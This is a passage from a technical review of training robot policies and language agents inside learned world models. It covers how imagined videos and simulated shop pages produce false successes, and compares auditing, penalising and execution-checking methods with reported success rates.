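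On a real G1 robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR without its refinement step and 27 for the original policy. The three extra successes over this version of WoVR could easily be luck.

### Choosing real trajectories with imagined video

A more cautious design uses imagined videos to help choose the policy's training data, but never trains the policy on the videos themselves. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of existing trajectories for a robot to imitate. For each starting state, the method decides whether one of four alternative trajectories is a better example than the existing one. All of these trajectories are sequences of at most eight commands that the simulated robot has already carried out.

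Kong and colleagues built 32,000 pairs, each consisting of a real execution and an imagined video of the same actions, and used them to train two networks. The first, a reward model, predicts the quality of the real execution from the imagined video, as a score between 0 and 1. The second, an *auditor*, learns to detect when the reward model's prediction is too high. Its positive examples are trajectories with a predicted score of at least 0.58, a real score of at most 0.42, and a gap of at least 0.20.

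For each starting state, the method takes the alternative with the highest predicted score. This alternative replaces the existing trajectory only if its predicted score is more than 0.15 higher and the auditor estimates the risk at no more than 0.50. The policy then imitates the real execution of whichever trajectory remains, so a mistake can make the robot copy a clumsy movement but not one that works only in the video.

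The selection results show the same problem as the ten-action example, this time with real data. On 384 test states, taking the highest predicted score led to 310 replacements, of which 219 (71%) were worse than the trajectory they replaced. Requiring a lead of 0.15 reduced this to 121 of 186 (65%), and adding the auditor reduced it to 59 of 111 (53%). The average quality of the selected data still rose, because the good replacements gained more than the bad ones lost.

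The imagined videos provided little of the information about the outcome that real videos did. A reward model that saw only the first image, the instruction and the actions picked the best of the five trajectories 30% of the time. Adding the imagined video raised this to 33%, while adding a video of the real execution instead raised it to 51%.

Kong and colleagues then trained policies on 800 selected trajectories and tested them on all four LIBERO suites, with three training runs for each method.

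| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Existing trajectories only | 73.25% |
| Highest predicted score | 74.23% |
| Highest predicted score, with a lead of 0.15 | 74.78% |
| The same, with the auditor | 76.25% |

The full method gained 3.00 points over the existing trajectories, and the auditor contributed 1.47 of them. About half of the auditor's contribution came from making fewer replacements. When Kong and colleagues made the same number of replacements but chose those with the largest predicted lead, the policy reached 75.55%. Choosing them by the auditor's risk estimate instead added the remaining 0.70 points. The gain held in all three training runs, but it is small relative to the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.6 points.

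They also tried the selection on a real robot arm, using recorded videos instead of imagined ones. Out of 60 selected trajectories, the number that completed the task without a collision or other fault rose from 35 to 42. They did not train a policy on these selections.

### False successes in an online shop

The most detailed study of these errors, *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), used WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. A language agent reads a request, searches the catalogue, chooses options such as size and colour, and buys something. An attempt succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement.

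A language model with 7 billion parameters learned the task in the real WebShop program. In a separate run, it learned from a simulation by a second language model of the same size, which wrote the pages the shop would have shown and predicted whether the purchase had succeeded. After 120 updates, the agent trained in the real program succeeded on 65.0% of the test tasks, compared with 51.5% for the agent trained in the simulation.

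Because WebShop is a program, Mao and colleagues could reset it and replay the exact actions from each imagined attempt. Out of 1,024 imagined attempts, 37 were false successes after 30 updates and 131 after 75. *False failures*, attempts that the model scored as failures but that really worked, stayed between 8 and 12. Random mistakes would be expected to increase both kinds of error as the policy moved into unfamiliar behaviour. An increase in false successes alone is the expected result if training selects for inflated rewards.

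They repeated the test with nine versions of the agent from different stages of training, for 9,216 attempts in all. The model mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of attempts, depending on the version. Since each group contains eight attempts, a much larger share of groups, between 22.7% and 44.5%, had at least one wrong label.

Mao and colleagues then measured the *advantage error*, which is the average change in a group's advantages after correcting all its labels. In the earlier example with two reported successes, it is 0.49. Of the 434 groups with a wrong label, 422 had a nonzero advantage error, with a median of 0.68. In the other 12, all eight labels were wrong in the same way, so correcting them did not change the advantages. In one task, a single wrong label changed the advantages by 0.82 on average.

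An even more extreme case occurred in other environments, where an agent uses software tools. Two ways of judging success disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 labels, yet 139 of the 144 groups had zero advantages under both. A judge's error rate can therefore be a very poor measure of how much it misleads the policy.

Differences between the generated and real pages were also a poor predictor of wrong final labels. In a separate sample of 512 attempts, the real shop offered different buttons and links from the generated one in 456, but only 11 final labels were wrong. Penalties based on disagreement about the next state have the same drawback.

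Several experiments suggest that the false successes cause much of the damage. Mao and colleagues started from one version of the agent and trained it for 30 more updates, using only imagined pages. The agent reached 51.0% with the model's rewards and 60.0% with the real rewards. In another experiment, they corrected the labels in a random half of the groups.

| Correction | Success rate |
|---|---|
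| None | 45.0% |
| False failures only | 52.5% |
| False successes only | 60.5% |
| Both | 55.0% |

Oddly, correcting both kinds of error worked less well than correcting the false successes alone. With 200 test tasks, each of these rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and using a single training run adds more noise, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

### Deciding which attempts to check

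Replaying every attempt in the real program would lose the efficiency gained by using a model, so Mao and colleagues looked for the best way to choose a quarter of the groups to check. Their rule selects the groups whose advantages would change most, rather than those that probably contain the most wrong labels. If the model labels all eight attempts in a group as successes and all eight labels are probably false, a check is likely to replace eight equal rewards with eight other equal rewards, which would leave the advantages unchanged.

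1. A simple text classifier reads each imagined attempt and estimates the probability that its actions would really succeed.
2. The program draws 128 sets of hypothetical labels for the group from these probabilities.
3. It computes how much the group's advantages would change under each set, and averages the results.
4. It replays the four highest-scoring groups out of every 16 in the real shop and replaces their labels. The other groups keep the model's labels.

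They took the agent that had trained in the model for 75 updates and continued training it until update 120, using different rules for choosing the checks. The second column of results comes from a larger set of 500 tasks.

| Groups to check | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| Most probable errors | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Largest expected change in advantages | 61.0% | 62.0% |

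All three rules check the same number of groups, so choosing the groups well added 7.5 points on the first set of tasks and 7.0 on the second. Training from the beginning produced smaller gains over random checks, averaging 2.5 and 3.0 points over three runs. Mao and colleagues fixed only one comparison in advance, which used 500 further tasks and treated the rewards differently. In that comparison, the rule scored 66.4% and random checks scored 64.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the true difference may be zero.

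Training the classifier also required replaying 13,248 attempts, which took up to three times as many real actions as the checks in one full training run. But the classifier can be used for many runs, and a version trained on 1,024 attempts still did better than random checks (64.5% against 61.5%).

A more accurate classifier did not produce a better agent. Mao and colleagues compared the simple classifier, which only counts words and pairs of words, with a neural network that was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting success. With the same number of checks, the agent trained with the simple classifier scored 61.4% on the 500 tasks, while the agent trained with the neural network scored 54.6%.

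The balance of errors was different in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Mao and colleagues replayed attempts from an agent that was no longer learning and found 97 false failures and 45 false successes. A method that corrects only apparent successes would miss most of these errors. For example, Dual-Noise Verification generates a second video only for apparent successes, and HaWMPO's formula never changes a reward of 0, whatever the hallucination score. The rule based on advantages covers both kinds of error. The groups it chose in ALFWorld would have changed by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen groups. Mao and colleagues did not train an agent with these checks in ALFWorld, so the effect on the agent's success rate is unknown.

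### When training in a model beats training for real

The WebShop agent did worse after training in the model, but several robot policies trained in a model did better than those trained in the real environment. Given the same 2,500 real trajectories per suite, WoVR averaged 69.5% on LIBERO, while GRPO without a model averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues report 66.0% for a policy trained in a video model whose training data included 500 trajectories from the target suite, compared with 58.8% for training directly on 2,560 real trajectories.

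These comparisons hold the amount of real data fixed or favour the real environment, but they do not hold the amount of practice fixed. In Wang and colleagues' test, 2,560 real episodes were enough for only ten updates of the policy, whereas the policy could make up to 50 updates inside the video model without more real data. (The video model had also learned from rollouts on 90 other LIBERO tasks, which are not counted in the 500 trajectories.) In WebShop, both agents received the same number of updates, and the one trained in the real program did better. Training in a flawed model can thus work better when real attempts are scarce, even though each imagined attempt is less reliable than a real one.

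Training in both the real shop and the model may work better than training in either alone. Mao and colleagues trained an agent for 30 updates in the real shop, then used the real shop for a random half of the groups and the model for the rest. After 150 updates it reached 68.5%, compared with 63.5% for training only in the real shop and 56.5% for training only in the model. It also needed 40% fewer real groups than the agent trained only in the real shop. The 5-point lead is a difference of ten test tasks in a single training run, but two other mixtures that began with the same real training also beat training only in the real shop, at 64.5% and 67.0%.

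Some methods use no real environment. Li and colleagues describe Simia, in which a language model simulates the user, the agent and the environment. It produced more than 90,000 artificial transitions from a handful of example trajectories. Such data cost very little, but Li and colleagues warn that they may imitate the environment less faithfully.

### Penalising, discarding and checking

Suppose each method correctly identifies the false success in the group with two reported successes. A penalty might halve its reward, Dual-Noise Verification would remove it from the comparison, and a check by execution would relabel it as a failure.

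| Response | True success | False success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| Halve the reward | 2.18 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
| Discard the attempt | 2.27 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Check and relabel | 2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

After the penalty, the policy still learns to repeat the false success, but less strongly. In this group, the false success's reward would have to fall below one seventh before its advantage became negative. Discarding the false success stops the policy from learning it, but only the check teaches the policy to avoid it.

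If the suspicion is wrong, the order of these options changes. Halving the reward of a true success still gives the policy some reason to repeat it, while discarding the success wastes a good example. This waste matters most on hard tasks, where successes are rare. A check restores the correct label whether the suspicion is right or wrong.

No published experiment compares the three on the same tasks, and the reported gains come from different starting policies and video models. Their requirements are easier to compare. Dual-Noise Verification needs only extra computation. HaWMPO needs real recordings to train its scoring network, which may become unreliable as the policy moves away from those recordings. Checking needs the real environment throughout training. This is easy in WebShop, where a program can restore the starting page and repeat the same clicks. On a live website, a purchase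 may be impossible to undo, and on a robot, checking an imagined grasp means attempting it with the real arm.
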